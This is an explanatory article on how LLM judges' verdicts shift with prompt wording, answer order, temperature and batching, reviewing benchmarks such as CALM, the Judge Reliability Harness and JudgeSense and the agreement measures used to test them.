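# How prompt changes, anchoring and familiarity shift the scores of LLM judges

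## What an LLM judge is and what should not change its verdict

An LLM judge is a large language model that receives an instruction and one or more answers, usually written by other language models, and returns a score, a label or a preference. Developers use this verdict in place of a human rating because human raters are slow and expensive, and because open-ended text, such as a summary or a chat reply, has no single correct form that a program could check. Whether the verdict is a good substitute depends partly on whether it reflects only the quality of the answer or also shifts with the phrasing of the instruction, a score already in the prompt or the name of a supposed author.

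*Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara, 2024) is an early study of three influences that should not change a judge's verdict: prompt sensitivity, anchoring (an earlier score influences the next one) and familiarity (predictable text scores higher than it should). Its judges were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both several generations old by late 2026, so the study is a better guide to which questions to ask than to how current models behave.

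### Where judges are in use

The practice began with benchmarks such as MT-Bench, which puts open-ended questions to chat models and has a judge decide which reply is better. Industry later adopted it too. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) cite hundreds of documented production deployments of language models that use judges for evaluation.

In safety testing, the judge reads a record of what an AI agent did, together with a written policy, and returns "safe" or "unsafe". Benchmarks treat these labels as ground truth. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) point out in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* that model rankings and deployment decisions depend on them. Judges also screen changes before release. *Rethinking LLMOps for Fraud and AML* (2026) describes a design for teams fighting fraud and money laundering in which a panel of judges scores the output of a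 new model or prompt against a rubric that investigators wrote. The scores inform the decision to promote the change or roll it back.

A wrong verdict has the widest effect when the judge is used in training, because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. A program can often check answers in mathematics and code, but for open-ended tasks a judge does the checking. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) describes the usual way to calculate the reward. The judge answers true or false for each criterion in a weighted list, and the reward is the total weight of the satisfied criteria divided by the total of all positive weights. If three criteria have weights 5, 3 and 2, an answer that meets all of them earns 1.0. If a change of phrasing turns the verdict on the first criterion to false, the same answer earns 0.5, and the model learns from that lower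 reward.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from DeepSeek, describes using this kind of rubric-guided data, with a language model as judge, for tasks that are hard to verify. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) lists Kimi K2, GLM-5 and Qwen3 as other systems that use rubric-like criteria in their training or data pipelines. Yet according to *Judging the Judges* (2026), research on such rewards has consistently treated the judge as a fixed implementation detail, usually a single model.

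### The parts of an evaluation prompt

The evaluation prompt is everything the judge reads. In the invented example below, the judge scores a short news summary from 1 to 5.

| Part | Words in the example prompt |
|---|---|
| Instruction | Rate the coherence of the summary below. Reply with one number only. |
| Rubric | Coherence means that the sentences connect and build one account. 1: the sentences do not connect. 3: some do. 5: each follows from the one before. |
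| Scale | Use whole numbers from 1 to 5. |
| Reference answer | This summary deserves a 5: "Engineers found cracks in two supports of the bridge. The council therefore voted to close it. Repairs will last until spring." |
| Metadata | Summary 14 of 100. Written by: System B. |
| Judged text | "Repairs will last until spring. The council voted to close the bridge. Engineers found cracks in two supports." |

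Few real prompts contain all six. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026), a benchmark for sensitivity to wording, scores summaries with prompts of two or three short sentences: an instruction, a scale labelled at both ends, and the text. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that a reference answer helps most on factual tasks where the judge may lack reliable knowledge.

Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured how much a rubric and a reference answer contribute by deleting one or both from a prompt that used a 1–5 scale. With GPT-4o as judge, the correlation with human scores was 0.666 for the full prompt, 0.638 without the reference answer, 0.591 without the rubric and 0.487 without either. Removing both lowered the correlation more for Llama 3.1 70B, from 0.641 to 0.346. These drops are weak evidence of instability, because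 a judge without a rubric has less information and its scores should change. The harder cases are edits that leave the information intact, such as reordering the rubric or adding a line of metadata that has no bearing on coherence.

### Scoring one answer or choosing between two

The example prompt is pointwise, meaning the judge scores one answer on its own. In pairwise judging, it sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Pairwise judging is the standard way to collect preferences, while *RealMath-Eval* (2026) associates pointwise scoring with tasks that need an absolute score, such as grading students against a rubric.

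A pointwise score can drop from 4 to 3 without changing how two systems rank, but a changed pairwise verdict reverses the winner. The order of the two answers can also influence a pairwise verdict, so careful tests show every pair in both orders.

### Temperature

A language model produces its verdict by assigning a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and then selecting one. The temperature, T, controls how often it selects a token other than the most probable one. At temperature 1, the model selects tokens according to the probabilities it assigned. Lower temperatures favor the more probable tokens by raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results so that they sum to one. Suppose a judge gives the score 4 a probability of 0.6 and the score 5 a probability of 0.4. It returns a 5 in about four runs in ten at temperature 1 and about three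 in ten at 0.5. At 0, it always returns a 4.

Earlier studies that Norman and colleagues review found that judges gave the same verdict on more than 95% of repeats at temperature 0, and on as few as 70% at temperature 1. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash rated 30 replies for flattery and deference on a scale from −10 to +10, five times at each temperature. The average standard deviation of a reply's five scores rose from 0.07 at temperature 0 to 1.01 at temperature 1. The order of the replies barely changed, but they came from three widely separated levels of flattery, so they were easy to rank consistently.

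Temperature 0 is therefore the common choice for stability tests, but the provider's servers can still introduce variation. One of the 25 judges in *JudgeSense* also does not accept an explicit temperature, so it ran at the provider's default. A repeatable score is not necessarily the better one. When Yamauchi and colleagues averaged five sampled scores from GPT-4o, the correlation with human judgments was 0.666, compared with 0.635 for the single most probable output. An average can be a value such as 4.5, while a single run can only give 4 or 5.

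### Correlation with human ratings

Developers usually validate a judge by comparing its scores with human ones. A common test set for summaries is SummEval, in which experts rated 1,600 machine-written summaries of news articles from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Three measures of correlation recur, all running from −1 to 1:

- Pearson's r measures how closely judge scores and human scores follow a straight line. With x for the judge and y for the humans, r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²), where x̄ and ȳ are the averages.
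- Spearman's ρ is the same calculation on ranks, so only the order of the items counts.
- Kendall's τ compares items two at a time. It takes the number of pairs that judge and humans put in the same order, subtracts the number they put in opposite orders, and divides by the number of pairs. The version τ-b adjusts the divisor for ties.

On a 1–5 scale, at least 20 of any 100 summaries must get the same score. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) warn in *Beyond correlation* that so many ties make rank correlations hard to interpret.

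The values vary widely. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026), seven judges, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had Pearson correlations of 0.48 to 0.58 with human coherence ratings on SummEval. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) reports correlations of 0.80 or more for 36 judges, including the small Llama 3.1 8B, on a different set of 1,994 items. A correlation therefore depends on both the judge and the items, and can't be assumed to hold on a new task.

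Disagreement among the human raters can also make a judge look better than it is. Elangovan and colleagues had Claude 3 Sonnet decide whether one sentence follows from another. Over all items, its chance-corrected agreement with the human majority was 0.72, slightly above the 0.70 among the humans. On the items where all the humans agreed, the judge reached only 0.83, compared with 1.00 among the humans.

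Averages also hide disagreement between judges and humans on single items. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), a panel of judges and a group of humans rated 300 samples of model behaviour on five traits. The correlations between their ratings of individual samples ranged from 0.14 to 0.60. They rose substantially when the researchers averaged the ratings for each of the 25 models, because errors in opposite directions cancel. Stureborg and colleagues found that GPT-4's individual scores were far from the experts' even where Kendall's τ exceeded 0.40, a level that many papers call strong.

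The same cancelling can hide how a judge responds to wording. In this invented example, a judge scores ten summaries under two instructions that ask for the same thing.

| Summary | Human score | Judge, wording A | Judge, wording B | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | +2 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 | −2 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 4 | +2 |
| 6 | 3 | 4 | 2 | −2 |
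| 7 | 4 | 3 | 5 | +2 |
| 8 | 4 | 5 | 3 | −2 |
| 9 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 10 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The judge's average score is 3.0 under both wordings, the same as the human average. Pearson's r (0.80), Spearman's ρ (0.80) and Kendall's τ-b (0.675) are also the same under both. But six of the ten scores change between wordings, each by two points, which is a flip rate of 60%. A release gate that accepts scores of 4 and above would pass four summaries under each wording, but summaries 6 and 8 would pass only under wording A, and 5 and 7 only under wording B.

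Real flips rarely cancel out this neatly, but over hundreds of items they only have to cancel roughly for the correlation to stay steady. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore warn that a judge can "correlate well in aggregate while flipping on individual items".

### The requirement under test

A judge's verdict should stay the same if the question and the quality of the answer stay the same. A perturbation is a deliberate change to the prompt or the judged answer, made to test whether the verdict changes. A meaning-preserving change is a perturbation that changes neither the question nor the answer's quality. Any effect it has beyond the judge's ordinary run-to-run variation is evidence that the judge is unreliable.

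Whether a change preserves meaning depends on what the judge has to assess. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of rewriting a sentence in a different register. The edit is harmless if the criterion is whether a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence, but not if the criterion is tone. The size of an edit doesn't determine whether it preserves meaning, since changing two words can alter what a claim covers and rewriting a whole paragraph may not.

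A judge can pass such a test without judging anything by returning the same verdict every time. Chen and colleagues therefore also require the verdict to change when an edit changes the correct answer. Weng and colleagues do the same for safety judges, since rewording a written policy would not affect a judge that ignored it. They pair reworded policies with deliberately stricter and more lenient ones.

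The second condition was harder to meet, at least on the task that Chen and colleagues chose. Seven judges assessed whether scientific claims overreached their evidence, and human annotators established which edits changed the right answer. The judges' thresholds were set so that at least 90% of verdicts stayed the same after harmless edits. Overall, 94.5% did, but only 31.9% of verdicts changed when they should have. The edits were deliberately small and the task narrow, so the 31.9% figure may not hold for other criteria, but it shows that a high stability score doesn't guarantee that a judge will change its verdict when it should.

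### Stable and wrong

A judge can also give the same wrong answer every time. The main score in *JudgeSense* is the share of items that get the same verdict under two wordings of the prompt, so a judge that gives the same wrong verdict under both wordings on every item scores 1.0, the maximum. Bellibatlu and colleagues intended this, and they report accuracy separately.

*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) gives a real example of judges that were consistent but unreliable. Nine people scored 300 answers from a small GPT-2 model on a scale from 0 to 100, and two small LLM judges scored each answer three times with an identical prompt. Llama 3 8B gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen2.5 7B did so for 92.3%. Yet the Pearson correlation with the average human score was only 0.275 for Llama and 0.340 for Qwen. Llama's scores were also too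 high by 23 points on average, and Qwen's by almost 10. Disagreement among the human raters cannot explain the gap, because their scores correlated with one another at 0.967.

Some newer judges show the same pattern as these older, smaller ones. Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges, including frontier models from spring 2026. Two models from 2025, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, repeated their own verdicts with a reliability above 0.95, yet the order of the answers still affected those verdicts. Each pair was shown in both orders, so an unbiased judge would pick the first answer half the time. Qwen 3 8B differed from that rate by 19 percentage points and Gemini 2.5 Flash by 12.5. Claude Opus 4.6 was within half a point of it, but GPT-5.4, from the same generation, was 8 points off.

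Repeating the judgment cannot expose an error of this kind, because the error repeats too. Exposing it requires either answers whose correct verdict is already known or a second version of the prompt. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) argues that every question about the judge itself requires one or the other. Known verdicts show how often the judge is right. A second version of the prompt shows whether the judge's decisions depend on the wording, and this test requires no labeled answers.

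## Building test prompts that ask the same question

A second version of the prompt can test a judge only if it asks the same question as the first. To build one, the tester chooses which part of the evaluation prompt to change, writes the variant, and checks that neither the question nor the quality of the answer has changed. The tester then adds some variants that should change the verdict, to catch a judge whose verdict never changes.

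The table below applies these steps to the invented prompt about the bridge, in which the judge scores a summary whose three sentences are in the wrong order.

| Part changed | Variant | Correct effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | How coherent is the summary below? Reply with one number only. | None |
| Instruction | How good is the summary below? Reply with one number only. | Unclear, because accuracy and style may now count |
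| Instruction and scale | How incoherent is the summary below? Reply with one number, where 5 means very incoherent. | A 2 becomes a 4 |
| Layout of the judged text | The same sentences with a blank line between them | None |
| Judged text | The same sentences in the order of events | The score rises |

Changing "how coherent" to "how good" broadens the question, so a different score would not be evidence against the judge. Each variant should also change only one thing. If a tester rewords the instruction and also drops the request for a single number, either edit could explain a new score.

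### Three frameworks compared

*Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces CALM, a set of tests for twelve biases. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) presents open-source software from RAND, a research institute, that generates tests for whichever judge a team uses. JudgeSense, the benchmark by Bellibatlu and colleagues, focuses on rewording the instruction.

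| Step | CALM | Judge Reliability Harness | JudgeSense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part changed | Judged answer or instruction | Judged answer or agent transcript | Instruction |
| Source of the variants | GPT-4-Turbo, plus fixed sentences | GPT-4o mini, and GPT-4o for transcripts | Five fixed templates per task |
| Check on the variants | Five people, by majority vote | A second model, then a human reviewer | An automatic audit |
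| Change that should move the verdict | Chaotic reasoning in the better answer | Reversed labels, edited transcripts, new answers for each score | Swapped order of the two candidates |

A good result on one framework is therefore weak evidence that a judge will do well on the others. A judge's scores could stay the same under every layout change in the Harness and still change when an instruction is reworded, which the Harness does not test.

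### CALM

CALM tested six judges: ChatGPT, GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-4o, GLM-4, Claude 3.5 and Qwen2 72B. All date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are mostly of historical interest, but the same design problems arise in later tests.

| Bias | What changes |
|---|---|
| Position | The order of the answers |
| Verbosity | The length of the worse answer |
| Sentiment | The tone of one answer: cheerful, sad, angry or fearful |
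| Authority | An invented book, quotation or web address in an answer |
| Compassion-fade | The names of the models that wrote the answers |
| Bandwagon | A sentence saying that most people prefer one answer |
| Distraction | An irrelevant sentence, such as one about an assistant's love of pasta |
| Diversity | A sentence giving an author's identity, such as refugee or Muslim |
| Fallacy-oversight | The reasoning in the better answer, which becomes chaotic |
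| Chain-of-thought | An instruction to solve the question before judging |
| Self-enhancement | The author of the answer: the judge itself or another model |
| Refinement-aware | The earlier draft, shown alongside the improved answer |

In most of these tests, the judge picks the better of two answers before and after the change. The "robustness rate" is the share of pairs on which the verdict stays the same, or one minus the flip rate. Ye and colleagues also send the unchanged prompt twice to measure how often the judge repeats its verdict.

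GPT-4-Turbo edited the answers under written guidelines. To make an answer longer, for example, it had to expand the text without adding information. Each edit had to preserve the answer's correctness and, as far as possible, its meaning, but be large enough for a biased judge to detect. Five students with experience in language processing then checked that each edit introduced only the intended bias, and a majority had to approve it.

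In the sentiment tests, the results depended heavily on which answer the tester edited. Claude 3.5 kept its verdict on only 26% of pairs when the better answer was given a sad tone, but on 97% when the worse answer was. The average over all four emotions and both answers was 66%, which hides this difference. Some of the drop may be fair judgment, because the questions were about mathematics and science, where a sad tone arguably makes an answer worse.

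The verbosity test lengthened only the worse answer. It can catch a judge that rewards length, but a judge that penalizes length would keep its verdict and look unbiased. Lengthening each answer in turn would expose both biases.

The choice of items also affects how stable a judge looks. The six judges repeated their verdicts on at least 97% of the mathematics and science pairs, but on only 86% to 93% of pairs from user-preference datasets. Ye and colleagues suggest that the answers in the preference pairs were closer in quality. A test set with only clear winners would therefore make most judges look stable, whatever the tester changed.

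Chaotic reasoning is the only edit in CALM meant to reverse the verdict. A reversal is correct according to the description of the test, but the formula for the robustness rate counts unchanged verdicts. The reported scores, from 0.917 to 0.985, could therefore mean that the judges caught nearly every fallacy or that they missed nearly every one. A separate score for the chaotic-reasoning edits would avoid this ambiguity.

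### The Judge Reliability Harness

The Harness starts from answers that already have a label or a score, and language models produce the variants:

- Label flips rewrite an answer so that it deserves the opposite label, while keeping its topic and structure.
- Layout changes add or remove blank lines, spaces within lines or indentation, and leave the words alone.
- Paraphrases change the wording and sentence structure but keep the facts.
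- Length changes produce a longer and a shorter version with the same content.
- Synthetic ordinal samples are new answers written to deserve each score on the scale. A second model scores every attempt, and if it misses the target, the generator tries again at a higher temperature.
- Edited agent transcripts either introduce a violation of the rubric or remove one. One model plans the edits, another makes them one by one, and a third summarizes the altered transcript so that later edits fit.

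The software also sends identical copies of an item to measure the judge's random variation.

In the published experiments, Gemini 3 Pro checked the rewritten answers. When it raised a safety error, GPT-4o mini checked them instead, and so approved its own edits. Human reviewers could then accept, edit or reject each item. They accepted all the rewritten text answers unchanged, but had to correct 14 of the 16 transcripts that were supposed to contain a new violation, mainly because GPT-4o's safety guardrails interfered with writing them. Only 2 of the 16 transcripts in which the model removed violations needed correction. Automatic generation was least dependable where the test required harmful content, which seriously limits its use for testing safety judges.

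### Results for four judges

Dev and colleagues tested four judges from 2024 or 2025: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. Three of the benchmarks contain single answers: PERSUADE has school essays scored from 1 to 6, HarmBench covers harmful content, and FORTRESS covers threats to national security and public safety. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that matched the target label, averaged over the four judges.

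| Test | PERSUADE | HarmBench | FORTRESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical copies | 37.5 | 68.2 | 83.3 |
| Layout (three tests) | 35.0, 52.5, 40.0 | 61.7, 55.0, 50.0 | 72.5, 82.5, 80.0 |
| Paraphrase | 60.0 | 71.7 | 57.5 |
| Longer answer | 42.5 | 76.7 | 65.0 |
| Shorter answer | 47.5 | – | 72.5 |
| Label flip | – | 63.3 | 50.0 |
| Synthetic ordinal samples | 68.0 | – | – |

Dev and colleagues conclude that layout changes reduce reliability more than paraphrases do. Their conclusion is supported by the results on HarmBench, where all three layout tests scored below both the paraphrases and the identical copies. But on FORTRESS, the paraphrases scored at least 15 points below every layout test.

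The low scores on PERSUADE can't be attributed to layout, so they don't support the conclusion. The identical copies scored only 37.5%, which is within the range of the layout tests. The scores are low because the Harness compares each verdict with a target label rather than with the judge's own verdict on the original. A judge that scored every essay one point too low would get 0% on every test, even if its verdicts never changed.

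Counting exact matches is also a harsh measure on a six-point scale, because a score one point off counts the same as a score four points off. The PERSUADE results look different when measured by average distance from the target. Across the four judges, that distance was 0.83 points for identical copies, 0.95 for paraphrases, and 1.30, 0.50 and 0.68 for the three layout tests. One layout change may have seriously hurt accuracy, but the other two left the judges closer to the target than the paraphrases did.

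All these figures come from very few items. The researchers picked ten from each of the three benchmarks to limit cost and reviewing time, so a single item moves a judge's score by ten points. A score of 40%, or four matches out of ten, has a 95% confidence interval of about 17% to 69%. The published HarmBench scores, such as 93.33%, fit fifteen items better than ten, but five more items would hardly narrow the interval. The results are enough to show that a team should test its own judge, but not to rank the four judges or the kinds of change.

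The label flips suggest that the judges often failed to change their verdicts when they should have. They averaged 50% on FORTRESS, which is what random guessing would score on a yes-or-no question. Some of these failures may be due to flaws in the test, since an imperfect flip leaves an answer with the wrong target label.

The fourth benchmark, AgentHarm, supplied the agent transcripts. Claude Opus 4.5 replaced Sonnet 4.5 as a judge there because Sonnet's written reasoning often contradicted its score. Opus 4.5 missed 5 of the 16 inserted violations, while the other three judges missed 2 each. Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 4 of the 16 corrected transcripts as violations, while the others flagged 1 each. Opus and Gemini each made 6 errors, so judges with the same total score can err in opposite directions. A test therefore needs both edits that should lower the verdict and edits that should raise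 it.

### How JudgeSense is built

JudgeSense takes 880 items from datasets that people had already labeled. The items are 250 true-or-false statements, 250 summaries to rate for coherence, 250 pairs of passages to compare for relevance to a medical query, and 130 pairs of chatbot replies. Each item includes its source dataset and row.

Each of the four tasks has five instruction templates, and each item appears under two of them. One pair for the true-or-false task reads "Is this statement factually correct? Answer YES or NO only" and "Is the following statement accurate? Answer with one word: YES or NO." The text to be judged is identical in both. The judge also receives each prompt twice, which makes it possible to separate the effect of wording from random variation.

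For the two tasks that compare candidates, every pair appears in both orders. Swapping the candidates should change the answer from A to B, so a judge that always answers A is right exactly half the time.

An automatic audit then reads the finished prompts and checks four properties:

- Both templates in a pair ask for the same set of labels.
- No label means opposite things in the two templates.
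- Each template uses the vocabulary of its own task.
- The two templates are not near-duplicates.

All twenty templates pass the audit. The audit checks the released files instead of the program that generated them, so it can also catch errors introduced during generation.

### The withdrawn first version

The audit exists because the first version of JudgeSense had serious defects. Bellibatlu and colleagues used that version to test thirteen judges in April 2026, then withdrew it after reviewers found the problems. Three of the defects show how a faulty test can produce convincing numbers.

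The first problem was the source of the items. The paper said they came from public datasets, but the program's code contained a fixed list of 75. The published benchmark had 500 pairs of prompts, so each item would have appeared in six or seven pairs on average. The confidence intervals were calculated as if the pairs were independent, so they were probably too narrow. The results also could not support any claim about the datasets the paper named.

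The order of the candidates caused a larger error. Twelve of the thirteen judges answered A to every relevance and preference question under both wordings, which gave them a perfect stability score of 1.0. The first paper reported that most of them still did so after the researchers swapped the order in about half the pairs, and attributed this to a bias toward the first position. But Bellibatlu and colleagues now state that the correct candidate came first in every pair. If so, A was always the right answer, and the test could not distinguish a perfect judge from one that answered A without reading the candidates. The rebuilt benchmark supports this explanation. It includes at least seven of the same models, and none of its 25 judges comes close to always giving the same letter on these two tasks, where the most uneven set of answers is comparable to a 70–30 split.

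The third defect was a template that reversed yes and no. Most of the templates for factual accuracy used YES for a correct response, but one read "Does this response contain factual errors? Answer NO (accurate) or YES (has errors)." Here is what happens when a perfect judge reads a true statement and a false one:

| Statement | Verdict under the usual template | Verdict under the reversed template | Recorded as |
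|---|---|---|---|
| True | YES | NO | A flip |
| False | NO | YES | A flip |

Five templates form ten pairs, four of which include the reversed template. If a benchmark used all ten pairs equally often, a judge that never made a mistake would have a flip rate of 40%. In the preliminary runs, all thirteen judges had flip rates near 37%. This uniformity revealed the problem, because judges that differ in size and training are unlikely to have the same weakness to the same degree. Once the researchers excluded the reversed template, flip rates on the task ranged from 1% to 11%. They have since withdrawn the data behind these figures but still defend the inference they drew from them.

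Converting the reversed answers back to the usual labels before comparing them would remove the false flips. It would also change what the test measures, because answering a reversed question correctly depends on comprehension. The rebuilt benchmark avoids this problem by asking every question in the same direction.

### Defects that survived the rebuild

The rebuild introduced new errors, which the researchers later found and corrected. The program assigned template pairs to items in a fixed rotation while it alternated between true and false statements. The two cycles lined up, so the correct answer could be predicted from the template pair alone. A judge that always answered YES would have seemed to strongly prefer some templates.

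In the preference task, some replies appeared in several comparisons with contradictory human labels, so a judge that reasoned correctly and consistently would have been marked wrong on nearly half the items.

An attempt to remove one error introduced another. Human raters had preferred the longer reply in about 70% of usable comparisons, so the researchers cut items until the longer reply won exactly half the time. They cut only comparisons that the longer reply had won, choosing them by vote margin. Afterward, the human vote was unanimous in 16% of the comparisons in one group and 54% in the other, so a judge that was good at close calls would have appeared biased about length. The final version matches the two groups on votes as well as length.

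The labels and summary statistics did not reveal any of these errors. The researchers found them by calculating how simple rules that require no understanding of the text would score, and they recommend doing this before testing any judge. On the final relevance task, always answering A scores 50.0%, picking the longer passage scores 48.2%, and picking the passage that shares more words with the query scores 54.0%. The last score has a 95% confidence interval of 47.8% to 60.0%, so shared words may still give a small advantage.

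### Whether two wordings are equivalent

A structural audit can detect a reversed label, but it cannot establish that two instructions ask for the same judgment. Bellibatlu and colleagues treat that equivalence as an assumption. In the preference task, one template asks which response is "better", another which is "of higher quality", and a third which is "stronger". All three pass the audit, but a reader could reasonably find a short, direct reply better for the person who asked and a longer one higher in quality. If a judge's verdict changes between these wordings, it may be because the question changed. This is less likely with the coherence templates, because all five use the word "coherence" or "coherent" and label the ends of the scale in the same way.

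Small differences in the requested format also matter. The audit flagged two relevance templates for not requiring the whole answer to be a single letter. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave unusable replies to 33% of prompts under one relevance wording and 12% under the other, so much of its apparent disagreement came from replies the software could not read. The researchers excluded that result from their comparisons between tasks.

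Other checks also have weaknesses. A second language model is cheap to run, but it may miss the same errors as the model that wrote the variant. Human reviewers can assess meaning, as annotators did for the edited scientific claims that Chen and colleagues used. But a high approval rate is weak evidence if the reviewers see the same few wordings repeatedly. Two annotators approved all 500 pairs in the first version of JudgeSense. Each task had only five templates, and with the reversed one removed, those pairs contained at most 36 different combinations of instructions.

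The rebuilt version has forty combinations, ten for each of four tasks, and nobody has independently scored them for equivalence. Several reviewers could do this in an afternoon, because the judged text is identical under both wordings and they would need to compare only the instructions. Including a few pairs with a known difference, such as the reversed yes-or-no question, would show whether the reviewers were reading closely.

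## Separating the effect of a change from random variation

If a judge gives a summary a 4 under one wording and a 3 under another, the wording may not be the cause, because the judge might also have given a 3 on a second try with the original prompt. A tester therefore needs to know the judge's repeat agreement, the share of items that get the same verdict when the judge receives the identical prompt twice. Repeat agreement is often below 100% even at temperature 0.

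### Why identical prompts get different verdicts

Computers store numbers with limited precision and round after each addition, so the order of a sum can change its result. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A language model performs many such sums to calculate a score, called a logit, for each possible next token.

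The output varies because a server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and its software chooses the order of the additions according to the batch's size and shape. Rounding alone would not cause this variation. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that a GPU returns exactly the same result every time it repeats a matrix multiplication on the same data. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the calculation can be deterministic for any given batch while the output still depends on which batch a request is in. Users cannot control how many other requests arrive at the same moment.

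The resulting differences are tiny, so they change a token only when the top two candidates are almost tied. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran a small open model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, on one text at a time and then on batches of 32. Batching changed 62 of 32,640 next-token predictions, while repeating the one-at-a-time run changed none. All 62 were among the 4.3% of predictions in which the logits of the top two tokens differed by less than 0.05.

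A judge that replies with a single number is vulnerable on items where two scores are almost equally probable. A judge that writes out its reasoning first has more chances to diverge, because one changed token can change the rest of the text. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that, before they tried to fix the problem through training, 53.8% of a small model's solutions to grade-school math problems differed in at least one token between batch sizes of 1 and 32.

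Software that keeps the order of additions fixed removes this source of variation but runs about half as fast. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reports that serving frameworks have begun to adopt it. But a team that uses a judge through a commercial API usually can't choose how the provider runs the model, so it has to measure the variation instead.

### Ten runs of the same judge

In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) measured this variation for four judges at temperature 0. Ten models each answered the prompts once, and every judge assessed the same stored answers ten times. On Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2, the judges compared each answer with one from a fixed reference model, and on MT-Bench they scored each answer from 1 to 10.

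The flip rate is the share of items whose verdict differs between two conditions, in this case two runs of the same prompt. Ten runs make 45 pairs, so Ayyagari calculated the share of pairs that disagreed on each item, then averaged those shares over all items. For MT-Bench, the verdict on an item is either that one of two models scored higher or that they tied, and any change between these three outcomes counts as a flip.

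| Judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench, first turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% | 0.74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% | 5.39% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% | 12.15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | – | 14.71% |

Sonnet 4.5's flip rate was about forty times Haiku 4.5's on both Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2. Using the same noise allowance for every judge, such as ignoring the first 5% of flips, would therefore be far too generous for one judge and too strict for another.

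The size of the gap is less certain than its existence. Ayyagari ran all four judges on one Google cloud platform and did not disable caching, in which a provider returns a stored reply to a prompt it has already processed. Caching can only lower the flip rate, so some of Haiku's apparent consistency may come from stored replies. Gemini also ran with the smallest reasoning budget the platform allowed. These judges are at least a generation behind the strongest models of late 2026, so the percentages are a poor guide to current models.

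Across repeated runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave more than one verdict on only 12.5% of the Arena-Hard comparisons. On those, its verdicts differed in 39.6% of run pairs. Multiplying the two figures gives the overall flip rate of 4.9%. More runs give each item more chances to change, so the 12.5% isn't comparable with a figure from a study that ran its judge twice.

Noise on single items had little effect on Gemini's rankings, and the same models made up its top three and top five in all ten runs. But Sonnet 4.5's top three on Arena-Hard differed in at least 51% of run pairs. Even Haiku's top five differed in at least 36%, because two models were nearly tied for fifth place and a few flips could swap them. A low flip rate therefore doesn't guarantee a stable ranking when the models are close.

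### Measures of agreement

The flip rate is one of several ways to compare two sets of verdicts. The table shows six of them for the invented example from the first section, in which a judge scored ten summaries under two wordings and six scores changed by two points.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | Items whose verdict changed ÷ all items | 60% |
| Mean absolute deviation | Average size of the change, ignoring its direction | 1.2 points |
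| Cohen's kappa | (Observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) | 0.25 |
| Fleiss' kappa | The same formula, extended to more than two verdicts per item | 0.25 |
| Distance-weighted kappa | 1 − (observed average squared distance ÷ the average expected by chance) | 0.40 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance), here with squared distances | 0.43 |

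Chance agreement is how often the two sets would match if the judge kept the same mix of scores but assigned them at random. Under each wording, the judge gives each of the five scores to two of the ten summaries. Chance agreement is therefore 5 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.2. Observed agreement is 0.4, so Cohen's kappa is (0.4 − 0.2) ÷ (1 − 0.2), or 0.25.

A low flip rate can be misleading when one label dominates. Suppose a safety judge reads 100 records twice and labels 95 of them safe each time. It calls 91 records safe in both runs and one record unsafe in both, and it changes its verdict on the other eight. The flip rate is only 8%, but the judge repeats just one of its five unsafe verdicts from the first run. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance (0.905 here), is only 0.16.

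Kappa has the opposite weakness. If half the records were unsafe, the same 8% flip rate would give a kappa of 0.84. A difference in kappa between two test sets may therefore come from their different mixes of labels rather than from how consistent the judge is. If the judge gives every item the same label in both runs, chance agreement is 1, so the formula divides by zero and kappa is undefined.

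Mean absolute deviation measures how far scores move on average, so a small value can hide a serious reversal on one item. A value of 0.04 over 100 items could mean that four scores moved by one point or that one score went from 1 to 5. The value also depends on the length of the scale, so a half-point shift matters more on a 5-point scale than on a 100-point one.

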